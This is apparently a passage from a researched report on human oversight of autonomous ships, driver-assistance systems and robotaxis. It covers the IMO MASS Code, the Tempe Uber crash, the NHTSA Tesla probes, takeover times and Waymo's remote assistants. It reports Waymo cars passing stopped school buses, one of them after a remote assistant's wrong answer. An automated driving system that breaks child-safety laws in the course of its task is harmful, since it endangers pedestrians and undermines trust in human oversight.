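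Paragraph 8.7.4 supports a milder reading, in which the operator must always be available, meaning awake, at the controls and not busy elsewhere, but need not watch continuously. It gives operators "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation before they take control, which they would hardly need if they were already following it. This reading seems more plausible, but it requires the machine to detect trouble early enough for the operator to catch up, and it gives no protection against faults the machine misses.

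Friedman is right that the code does not provide for a ship that nobody oversees. This was deliberate, since one of the code's stated objectives is to require human oversight, and the industry is moving in the same direction. Kei (2026), in *MASS Momentum*, describes a shift in focus from fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported ones. He is a vice president at ABS, an American organisation that sets technical standards for ships and inspects them.

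### One operator with several ships

The word "always" is hardest to satisfy when an operator has more than one ship. Take again the shore crew that oversees six ships, each of which needs the crew's full attention 5 percent of the time. If the problems are independent, the share of time in which at least one ship needs that attention is:

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26 percent

About a quarter of the time, then, the crew is too busy with at least one ship to be ready for all the others. With only two ships, this still happens nearly 10 percent of the time. Even on the milder reading of 8.7.2, somebody else has to be available during those periods.

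The code allows a centre to operate several ships and sets no maximum number per operator, leaving that decision to the approval process. Under paragraph 6.4.2, for example, if a centre's operators are approved to control one ship, adding a second may require a review of the assumptions behind that approval. The centre also needs a separate staffing document for each ship and an overall watchkeeping plan that every flag state concerned must approve. Two flag states could therefore inspect the same control room and disagree about whether it has enough people.

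Emergencies make staffing harder. After an emergency alarm, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over. The code doesn't expressly stop one person from being master of two ships, but a master dealing with a fire on one can't pay proper attention to the other, and a replacement would need time to learn the second ship's situation. The alert system should at least sort alerts by ship and let an operator pass one ship's alerts to a colleague.

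British guidance on remotely operated vessels, *MGN 703 information concerning the training and competence of remote operators*, lists the minimum number of operators needed "in all operating conditions, including emergencies" as a point to consider. This is a sensible test of a proposal for one operator to run six ships, because sharing an operator brings savings in quiet periods but is risky when the ships are busy.

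### What the goals leave open

The code is goal-based, so it states what a ship must achieve and leaves the method to the owner. For example, an autonomous navigation system must maintain "adequate situational awareness", but the code does not specify how far away the system must detect a fishing boat or what share of fishing boats it may miss.

Talbot defends this goal-based approach because autonomous vessels range from small survey craft to large ships, and the technology changes too quickly for rules about particular designs. But somebody still has to turn each goal into a test that a ship can pass or fail. He warns that operators, suppliers and regulators may develop incompatible methods if each does this separately.

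The code doesn't mention sound signals, but the collision regulations still apply, so a crewless ship presumably needs microphones and either software or a person to interpret the sounds. The flag state has to decide how well this must work. The code covers radio calls a little better. Operators ashore should be able to monitor what the ship receives and communicate through it, so they could answer a fishing boat's call much as an officer on the bridge would. The code sets no time limit for replying and has no rule on whether software may reply instead.

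The code also has no separate requirements for learned components. It says all software should be "transparent and explainable" for every decision-making process. A strict flag state might therefore have to reject the neural networks that many designs use to recognise images, while a more lenient one might accept records of the training data and test results as evidence. EASA's proposals for aviation cover such evidence in much more detail. The code's only sentence on bias tells developers to prevent it but doesn't define it.

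### What another country can ask for

The flag state's approval doesn't guarantee that other countries will accept the ship. IMO urges governments to help ships that comply with the code operate safely, but it can't require them to. Friedman pointed out that a ship whose sensors collect information near a foreign coast might lose its right of innocent passage, the right to cross another state's territorial waters peacefully.

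The U.S. Coast Guard's *Oversight of Unmanned, Autonomous and Remote-Control Operations* (1 June 2026) tells its local officers how to assess these vessels. This guidance is not legally binding and does not implement the MASS Code.

Much of the instruction concerns uninspected vessels, which have no specific US rules on autonomous technology. Owners should notify the Coast Guard officer in charge of the port area before they start. They should also have a concept of operations ready, including a plan for lost communications, evidence of the operators' training and an explanation of how the vessel will follow the collision regulations. The officer can restrict the operation until the risks are clear. The Coast Guard again urged operators to notify it as early as practical in a later notice carried by Marine Technology News (2026).

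The instruction is stricter for vessels that require Coast Guard inspection, which include tankers and other cargo ships. Local officers cannot accept fewer licensed people than the legal minimum, however good the automation is. They must also consult headquarters about any plan to station watchkeepers outside a control station such as the bridge or engine room. The Coast Guard may allow trials of autonomous systems under human supervision, and it encourages owners to record hours of use and alarms as evidence for permanent approval. An American ship designed to meet the MASS Code with its whole crew ashore might still not get permission to sail that way.

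### The way to a binding code

IMO plans to develop a mandatory version of its voluntary code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026). Before that, in an "experience-building phase", it will collect and analyse data on how the voluntary code works and look for provisions that need changing. The Maritime Safety Committee is due to work on the framework for this phase at its next session, scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*), so there was no outcome as of early December.

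Two years is a short time to learn how safe these ships are. Suppose, for illustration, that conventional cargo ships have one serious accident per 100 ship-years. Showing with 95 percent confidence that crewless ships have a lower rate would take about 300 ship-years without a serious accident, by the same formula as for failure-free software tests. That is 150 ships sailing for two years, and IMO describes the number of crewless or remotely operated ships as limited. The drafters of the mandatory code will probably have to rely mainly on trials, near misses and engineering judgement.

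## What does a driving computer do, and when must the person in the car take over?

A driver who takes over from a car's computer at motorway speed has far less time to react than an officer on a ship. How much the driver can safely leave to the computer depends on which parts of driving it handles and how early it can detect that the driver must take over.

### From sensors to steering

Many times a second, a driving computer detects what is around the car, predicts how those things will move, plans a path, and then steers, brakes or accelerates to follow it.

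Most driverless cars detect their surroundings with a combination of cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected pulses of laser light. The software merges their measurements, much as an autonomous ship's does, and a neural network classifies each object, for example as a car, cyclist or pedestrian. Many systems also match the sensor data against a detailed stored map to work out exactly where the car is.

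The classification matters for the next step, prediction, because a cyclist and a parked van in the same place will probably do different things. The software usually predicts several possible paths for each object and gives each path a probability.

The planner then compares many possible paths for the car itself. One simple way is to add up penalties and pick the path with the lowest total:

cost of a path = probability of a collision × penalty for a collision + penalty for delay + penalty for discomfort

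Suppose the car is behind a cyclist who is approaching a parked van, and the software puts the chance that the cyclist will swing out into an overtaking car at 10 percent. If the engineers set the penalty for a collision at 1,000 and for each second of delay at 1, overtaking now has an expected penalty of 100 and waiting four seconds has a penalty of 4, so the car waits. It would overtake only if the probability were below 0.4 percent. The decision depends on a prediction, which may be wrong, and on penalties that engineers chose.

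The last step is control. To follow a bend of radius R, a car with a distance L between its axles has to turn its front wheels by about arctan(L / R). If L is 2.8 metres and R is 50 metres, that is 3.2 degrees. The controller then uses feedback to correct any drift from the planned path, as an autopilot does.

### Separate modules or one network

In a modular system, separate programs do these jobs and pass on their results in a fixed format, such as a list of objects with their types, positions and speeds. Engineers can test each program by itself, and after a crash they can read the list to find out where the error began. But the list leaves out anything the engineers didn't include in the format. For example, a pedestrian's glance over her shoulder is a good clue to whether she will step into the road, but an entry with only her position and speed omits it.

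The alternative is a single network that takes in camera images and puts out a path or steering commands. Developers usually train it on recordings of human driving, so it can learn to use clues that nobody thought to list. Tesla moved towards this design in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. In the release notes, Tesla claimed that one network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of handwritten code for driving on city streets. But engineers have much less to inspect when something goes wrong, and retraining the network to fix one fault may change its behaviour in other situations.

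A network that learns by copying people may also struggle to recover from mistakes, because good drivers rarely drift towards the kerb and the recordings contain few examples of how to get back. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that if a network makes a mistake with probability ε at each of T steps, and every mistake leaves it in an unfamiliar situation where it makes more, the expected number of mistakes can grow as fast as εT² instead of εT. For 100 steps and an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number is up to 1 instead of 0.01. Developers reduce the problem by adding examples of recovery, often from simulation.

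A developer can also combine the two designs. They can train the whole chain together, still have it produce a readable list of objects, and add a hand-coded safety check on the final path.

### The death in Tempe

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) makes a modular system's errors easy to follow. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a test car was driving itself at 45 mph (72 km/h) through Tempe, Arizona, with an operator in the driver's seat. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the car hit her.

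| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
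| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so they had programmed it to delay braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits. In that case, the system was designed only to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, not to brake hard to reduce the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph and she died.

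By a rough calculation, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within its own limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake. It was about 50 metres away when it first classified her as a bicycle, but only about 22 metres away when it recognised the emergency. The sensors had detected her early enough, but errors in classification and prediction delayed that recognition until the car was too close to stop.

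The operator's job was to catch such errors. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB found that while the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

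Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car. Its system also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The NTSB criticised Uber for doing too little to counter operators' complacency, and Arizona's transport department for overseeing the tests too loosely.

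After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking available during tests. It also changed its software to keep an object's tracking history and to brake as hard as its limits allowed, even when braking could not prevent a crash.

### Who has to watch the road?

Uber was developing a car that would not need a driver, but its test car still needed someone to watch the road. The easiest way to understand SAE International's levels of driving automation is to ask who has to watch the road at each level.

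| Level | What the feature does | Who must watch the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver |
| 3 | Drives under set conditions | The system, but the driver must answer a takeover request |
| 4 | Drives under set conditions and reaches a fallback state by itself | The system |
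| 5 | Drives wherever a competent person could | The system |

A level describes a feature, not the whole car, so one car can offer level 2 in town and level 3 on a motorway. The levels also don't measure how well a feature drives. A feature that can stop at traffic lights, change lanes and drive for an hour without a mistake is still level 2 if the driver has to watch for mistakes.

At level 3, the driver may stop watching the road. If a lorry ahead sheds its load, the system has to detect the obstacle and respond, whereas at level 2 that is the driver's responsibility. But a level 3 driver still can't go to sleep or move to the back seat, because they may have to take over at short notice.

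At level 4, the car does not rely on the person inside to take over. Within its operational design domain, it must reach a fallback state by itself, even if everyone aboard is asleep or the car is empty. A level 5 car would not be limited to such a domain, but nobody sells one.

### How a level 2 car checks on its driver

A level 2 system depends on the driver's attention, so the car needs a way to measure it. The oldest method uses a sensor in the steering column to detect the slight twist a resting hand applies to the wheel. The sensor is inexpensive, but a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone, and some drivers have hung a weight on the rim to imitate a hand. Other cars have a touch sensor in the rim, which detects skin even when the hand applies no force but still can't show where the driver is looking.

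A camera facing the driver comes closer to measuring attention. Software finds the face, estimates the direction of the head and eyes, and times how long they point away from the road. If the driver looks away for too long, the car shows a warning, then sounds an alarm, and may then slow down and switch the feature off. Sunglasses or darkness can interfere, although infrared light helps with both. Even a perfect camera measures only where the driver is looking, and a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

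UNECE, the United Nations commission whose forum writes international vehicle rules, has a separate regulation for "driver control assistance systems". The regulation treats them as level 2 and requires them to monitor whether the driver is engaged.

### The Autopilot investigation

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, spent nearly three years investigating whether Tesla's checks were good enough. Autopilot, Tesla's basic level 2 system, keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the one in front. The investigation began in August 2021 with 11 incidents in which Teslas using Autopilot had encountered stationary emergency vehicles.

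NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reviews 956 reported crashes involving Teslas. Investigators excluded about half, for instance because another vehicle was at fault or the data was too poor. In 211 of the remaining 467, the Tesla hit something in front of it. In 145 it left a slippery road, and in 111 the driver had apparently turned off the automatic steering by accident. This last group involved mode confusion, because nudging the wheel cancelled the automatic steering but left cruise control on.

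The frontal crashes are the best evidence about drivers' attention. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes where investigators could measure this, and for more than ten seconds in 19. Investigators also found that in 82 percent of a group of 135 incidents, drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, even though they had satisfied Tesla's attention checks.

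The figures are too incomplete to establish how often Autopilot crashes. Tesla's data came mostly from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and NHTSA noted that airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to US police. The figures also leave out crashes that an attentive driver prevented. NHTSA based its case on the circumstances of the crashes and on a comparison with other makers' systems. The other systems it tested let a driver adjust the steering and then resumed automatically, whereas Tesla's resisted the driver and switched off. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a permissive system with weak checks on the driver. It also found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part.

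Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 affected cars in the United States on 12 December 2023. The remedy was a software update that enlarged the warnings on some models and checked drivers more strictly just after they switched Autopilot on and when they approached traffic lights or stop signs off the highway. It also suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly ignored warnings. To reduce the mode confusion, the update let drivers choose a setting in which nudging the wheel switched off the cruise control as well as the automatic steering.

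By the last quarter of 2025, almost 99 percent of the cars had the update, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The figures show how quickly software can reach cars already on the road, but not whether the update worked. NHTSA had opened an inquiry into that question in April 2024. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, listed 20 crashes of the same three types in updated cars. With the cabin camera covered, the agency's testers found no difference between the old and updated software in when the warnings began. Drivers of recalled cars also had to turn on the setting meant to prevent mode confusion, and could turn it off again while driving.

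### Tesla's supervised system

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also drives on city streets. Despite its name, it is a level 2 system, so the driver has to watch constantly.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded an investigation into how Tesla's FSD copes with glare, fog and dust. The system relies on cameras alone and has software meant to detect when they can no longer see well enough and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect the poor conditions or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also suspected that some such crashes went unreported because of gaps in Tesla's data. In a notice (2026), the agency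 estimated that the upgraded investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

Drivers can often see fog, but they can't tell from their seat how badly low sun is affecting a camera. If the car doesn't warn them, they have little reason to be more careful than usual.

Another investigation concerns illegal manoeuvres, including driving through red lights. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) put the number of vehicles at about 2.9 million. Electrek reported that by March 2026 the investigation covered 58 incidents, and that NHTSA was separately examining how Tesla reports crashes. In April, NHTSA closed a case on a feature that lets owners summon a parked car by phone. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reported that the incidents were mostly minor, with no known injuries, and that Tesla had updated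 the software.

In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths, based on federal records. Tesla's systems were reportedly on during these crashes, but that doesn't establish that they caused them, and redactions in the records make it hard for outsiders to find out whether they did.

### Level 3 and the ten-second rule

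A manufacturer that wants to let drivers look away needs approval for a level 3 system. The main international standard is UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), on automated lane-keeping. A United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it, not including the United States or China.

The regulation limits these systems to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version, in force from January 2021, set a top speed of 60 km/h, which in practice limited them to motorway traffic jams. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). The amendment came into force in January 2023.

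While driving, the system must keep checking that the driver could take over. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the system must have detected at least two signs of availability in the past 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it hasn't detected them, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 more seconds it issues a takeover request, called a "transition demand" in the regulation.

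The car also issues a request when it is about to leave its permitted conditions, for instance at the end of the motorway. Any built-in screen that the driver is using for something else must then switch off at once, according to UNECE's introduction to the rules. The request must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car may begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre" once ten seconds have passed since the request started, or immediately if there is a severe failure. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. Under the original rules it stopped in its lane, but the amended rules also allow it to change lanes to reach a safer place.

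At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds. Braking at the permitted limit takes another nine seconds and 160 metres. The system must therefore be able to drive safely for 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre after the takeover request. At 60 km/h, the same sequence takes about 14 seconds and 200 metres.

### How long do drivers take?

*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, reports how quickly drivers resumed control after a takeover request. They tested 26 drivers in a simulator of a motorway at 70 mph and issued the requests when nothing dangerous was happening. The median time to resume control was about 4.6 seconds when drivers had been watching the road and about 6.1 seconds when they had been reading a magazine. Individual times ranged from about 2 seconds to almost 26.

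Bo Zhang and colleagues found much shorter times in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), which combined 129 studies. The mean times in those studies averaged about 2.7 seconds and ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a phone or looking at something else. Times tended to vary more where the average was longer.

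The two results are compatible. In many of the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, drivers faced an imminent crash, whereas Eriksson and Stanton's drivers had no reason to hurry. A level 3 system that gives ten seconds' notice should be closer to the second situation.

Ten seconds is therefore enough for a typical driver but not for every driver. Someone who needs 15 seconds can still take control while the car is slowing down, so the design doesn't depend on everyone meeting the deadline. The bigger problem is that these experiments mostly measured how long drivers took to steer, brake or switch the automation off. A person can do any of these before understanding the traffic around them, so a fast takeover may be a bad one. Most of the evidence also comes from simulators, where participants expect something to happen and know that they can't get hurt.

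### What is on the road at the end of 2026

Level 2 systems are by far the most common. NHTSA estimates that 3.2 million Teslas have FSD, whether or not their drivers use it. Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways, but a camera checks that they are watching the road. Many Chinese manufacturers sell similar systems.

Level 3 has sold poorly by comparison, though reliable sales figures are scarce. Honda leased 100 cars with the feature in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz introduced its Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, at up to 60 km/h, and later raised the limit to 95 km/h. It also offered a slower version in California and Nevada. BMW followed in Germany in 2024. In January 2026, press reports said Mercedes would leave Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class for now. China approved its first two level 3 models in December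 2025, for limited use in Chongqing and Beijing.

Level 4 cars are mostly robotaxis. The biggest American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, with about 4,000 cars in 15 US cities, according to InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There* (2026). Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (2026) cited Bloomberg figures in September that are consistent with that total, with more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. Earlier in 2026, Waymo reported over 500,000 paid rides a week, ten times as many as in May 2024 (UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026) cited a report that the company wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, which would have required doubling the fleet in little more than two months.

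Tesla's robotaxi fleet is smaller, and its size is less certain. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), an October notice about a petition alleging that the cars speed, estimated the fleet at 1,000 cars, including both the Model Y and the new Cybercab. A month earlier, the agency had given the same round number for the Cybercab alone. Uber, which now relies on other companies' technology, aimed to have 700 robotaxis on its network worldwide by the end of the year.

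China has several large fleets, but the available figures are about a year old and come from the operators. Baidu said its cars were providing 250,000 fully driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025. Pony.ai had nearly 1,000 robotaxis that November and planned to have more than 3,000 by the end of 2026.

Tesla's Cybercab entered commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, initially in small numbers. It has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger can't take over, and if the car gets stuck, any help has to come from outside. On the day service began, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

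## Who helps a driverless car when it does not know what to do?

Driverless cars sometimes get stuck, for instance at a road closure that isn't on their map. All seven American companies that a US senator questioned in 2026 employ people in distant offices to help. Most of these people provide remote assistance, sending advice or approval while the car steers and brakes itself. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compared the job at Aurora, a driverless truck company, to that of a dispatcher who advises human drivers. In remote driving, a person instead controls the steering, braking or speed from a distance.

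### How a car gets help

Suppose a robotaxi reaches a hotel entrance where a lorry is blocking the lane and a man in a bright jacket is waving. The software can't interpret the scene with enough confidence, so the car stops and sends a request for help, with its camera pictures, to a remote assistant. In the design described in Motional's letter to the senator, the car also sends a proposed plan. The assistant can approve it or suggest another path, such as two lane changes to get round the lorry. The car checks the suggestion against its current sensor data and follows it only if the way is clear. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, the car stays in its fallback state and Motional may send someone to it.

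Waymo sends each request to an assistant from a pool who has the right training. The tasks range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle. According to Waymo's letter, an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car usually resolves the question by itself before the answer arrives.

A senior team in the United States deals with crashes, police and towing. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The NTSB reported that an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

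### Driving from a distance

Tesla gives its remote staff more power. They can move a car a short way forwards or backwards, change its path and, as a last resort, drive it. According to Tesla's letter, they can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla's reason is that driving a car remotely out of a bad place is quicker than waiting for an employee or a firefighter to reach it.

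Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that comes close. A specially trained employee can use it to prompt a car that has stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the wheels at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

Senator Markey (2026) argued that it can be hard to tell driving a car from giving it specific directions. One useful test is whether the car or the remote worker has to avoid a collision. If a remote assistant suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car has to detect the cyclist and wait. A remote driver has to notice the cyclist themselves, although automatic braking may provide a backup.

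Chinese companies appear to rely more on remote driving, but there is little recent public evidence. Baidu announced a service in 2020 that lets a person take over a robotaxi through a 5G connection. In its letter, Waymo also contrasts its practice with that of "other U.S. and Chinese companies", but it competes with them and gives no figures.

### What seven companies told a senator

Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026. He published his findings on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Markey is a critic of the industry, and his evidence comes mainly from the companies' own letters and their answers to follow-up questions.

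None of the seven companies disclosed how often its staff help the cars. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests would not be informative, because its cars resolve most of them without help. Publishing the number of answered requests as well would address that concern, so it is a poor reason to withhold both figures. Motional reported that the share of its remote interactions concerning unusual stationary obstacles has fallen from about 90 percent in 2022 to about 6 percent. This suggests that its software has become better at handling such obstacles, but it does not show how often the cars need help overall.

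About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. They need a Philippine driving licence, not an American one, and Waymo trains them on local road rules. None of the other six companies uses assistants abroad.

Markey compared remote assistants to aircraft dispatchers, who need a federal licence. Waymo rejected the comparison in *Advice, not control* (2026) because dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish, whereas its assistants answer single questions and do not monitor cars. This limits the harm an assistant can do, but nobody is watching if a car makes a mistake without asking for help. Zoox, by contrast, told Markey that its staff monitor the fleet, though they give guidance only on request.

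### When a quarter of a second matters

Markey also asked how long a signal takes to travel between a car and an assistant. These are the one-way delays in his report, in milliseconds:

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 | Not given |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 | Not given |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 back to it | Not given |
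| Zoox | Not given | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not given | Not given |

A car at 30 mph (48 km/h) travels 13.4 metres per second, so in 250 milliseconds it covers:

13.4 × 0.25 ≈ 3.4 metres

A remote driver would therefore see the road as it looked when the car was 3.4 metres further back. If the command to brake takes as long to return, the two delays add 6.7 metres to the distance the car covers while the driver reacts. The car could easily stop on a crossing instead of before it. Markey cited research which found that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving worse. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, the car would travel only about 1.1 metres during each delay, which is one reason to keep remote driving slow.

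The 250-millisecond delay matters much less when the car is stationary. If an assistant takes five seconds to look at the pictures and answer, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second moves seven metres, compared with 35 centimetres during the delay. The car therefore has to check the scene again before moving, wherever the assistant works. The companies say their cars don't rely on assistants to avoid collisions. If they did, Markey's office would be right that every millisecond counts when a car in danger needs guidance. A short delay could still matter if a moving car needs help with something that changes quickly, such as a police officer's hand signals.

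### How many cars per assistant?

Waymo told Markey that its ratio of assistants to cars was confidential. But it also disclosed that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars:

3,000 / 70 ≈ 43 cars per assistant

This is only a rough guide to the workload because some of the cars are parked or charging at any given time, and the 70 include the team that handles crashes. The fleet has also grown since then. By comparison, guidelines that China's transport ministry issued in December 2023 require at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis.

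Whether 43 cars are too many depends on how often they need an answer, which Waymo doesn't disclose. Waymo provides 400,000 rides a week, or about 40 a minute. If, for illustration, each ride produced one request that took 30 seconds to answer, 20 of the 70 assistants would be busy on average, leaving 50 free.

Now suppose requests jump to 200 a minute. Seventy assistants can answer only 140, so the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait more than four minutes. As with one shore crew overseeing several ships, the average workload is a poor guide when a single cause affects many vehicles at once.

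### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes requested confirmation from an assistant first, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its service was much smaller. The cars sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in traffic.

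During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's robotaxis stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, according to company data cited by city officials (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). People had to move more than 60 of the cars by hand. In at least one case, emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold before reaching Waymo (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). Waymo told state regulators in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). It later apologised at a city hearing.

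Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The distinction is not entirely clear, because the software's cautious rule produced the requests that overwhelmed the staff.

Smith argued in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that waits for help in a live lane, where a human driver would not, has not reached a proper fallback state and arguably belongs at level 3, not level 4. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so answering requests in order of arrival may not clear a jam. Assistants may have to free the car at the front first, even if its request came last.

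The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo blamed the backlog rather than lost connections, but a car without a connection couldn't have sent a request for help.

Waymo paused the service and returned the cars to their depots in waves. It then began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This is cheaper than keeping enough assistants on duty for the worst day of the year. But fewer requests for help also mean fewer human checks, so the cars have to handle these junctions well enough on their own.

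### The school buses in Austin

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arms out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so in Austin. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. A software release from August had changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars slowed or stopped for a bus, then drove on because their software wrongly determined that they were in its way.

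Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The Austin school district had counted 19 violations by then. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

The violations continued after the update. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from NTSB investigation HWY26FH007, describes the best documented one. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

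The car then sent an assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, other drivers went past the bus. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, but nobody was hurt.

The November update could not have prevented the assistant's mistake, because the recall dealt with software that moved the car when it shouldn't have. On 12 January the car had stopped correctly, and the assistant gave it the wrong answer. In his report, Markey asked whether a slow connection or the lack of an American licence might explain the error. The NTSB hasn't said what the assistant saw or which licence they held. But the assistant was in the United States, and a delay of a fraction of a second is unlikely to be the cause, because the bus had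 its signals on before the car sent its question and the bus's stop arms were still out after the assistant answered.

By late January the district had recorded 23 violations, and it again asked Waymo to stop running during the hours when students use the buses (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The NTSB later began investigating another case from 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

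### Does a car reject bad advice?

All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin case is an exception if breaking a law meant to protect children counts as dangerous.

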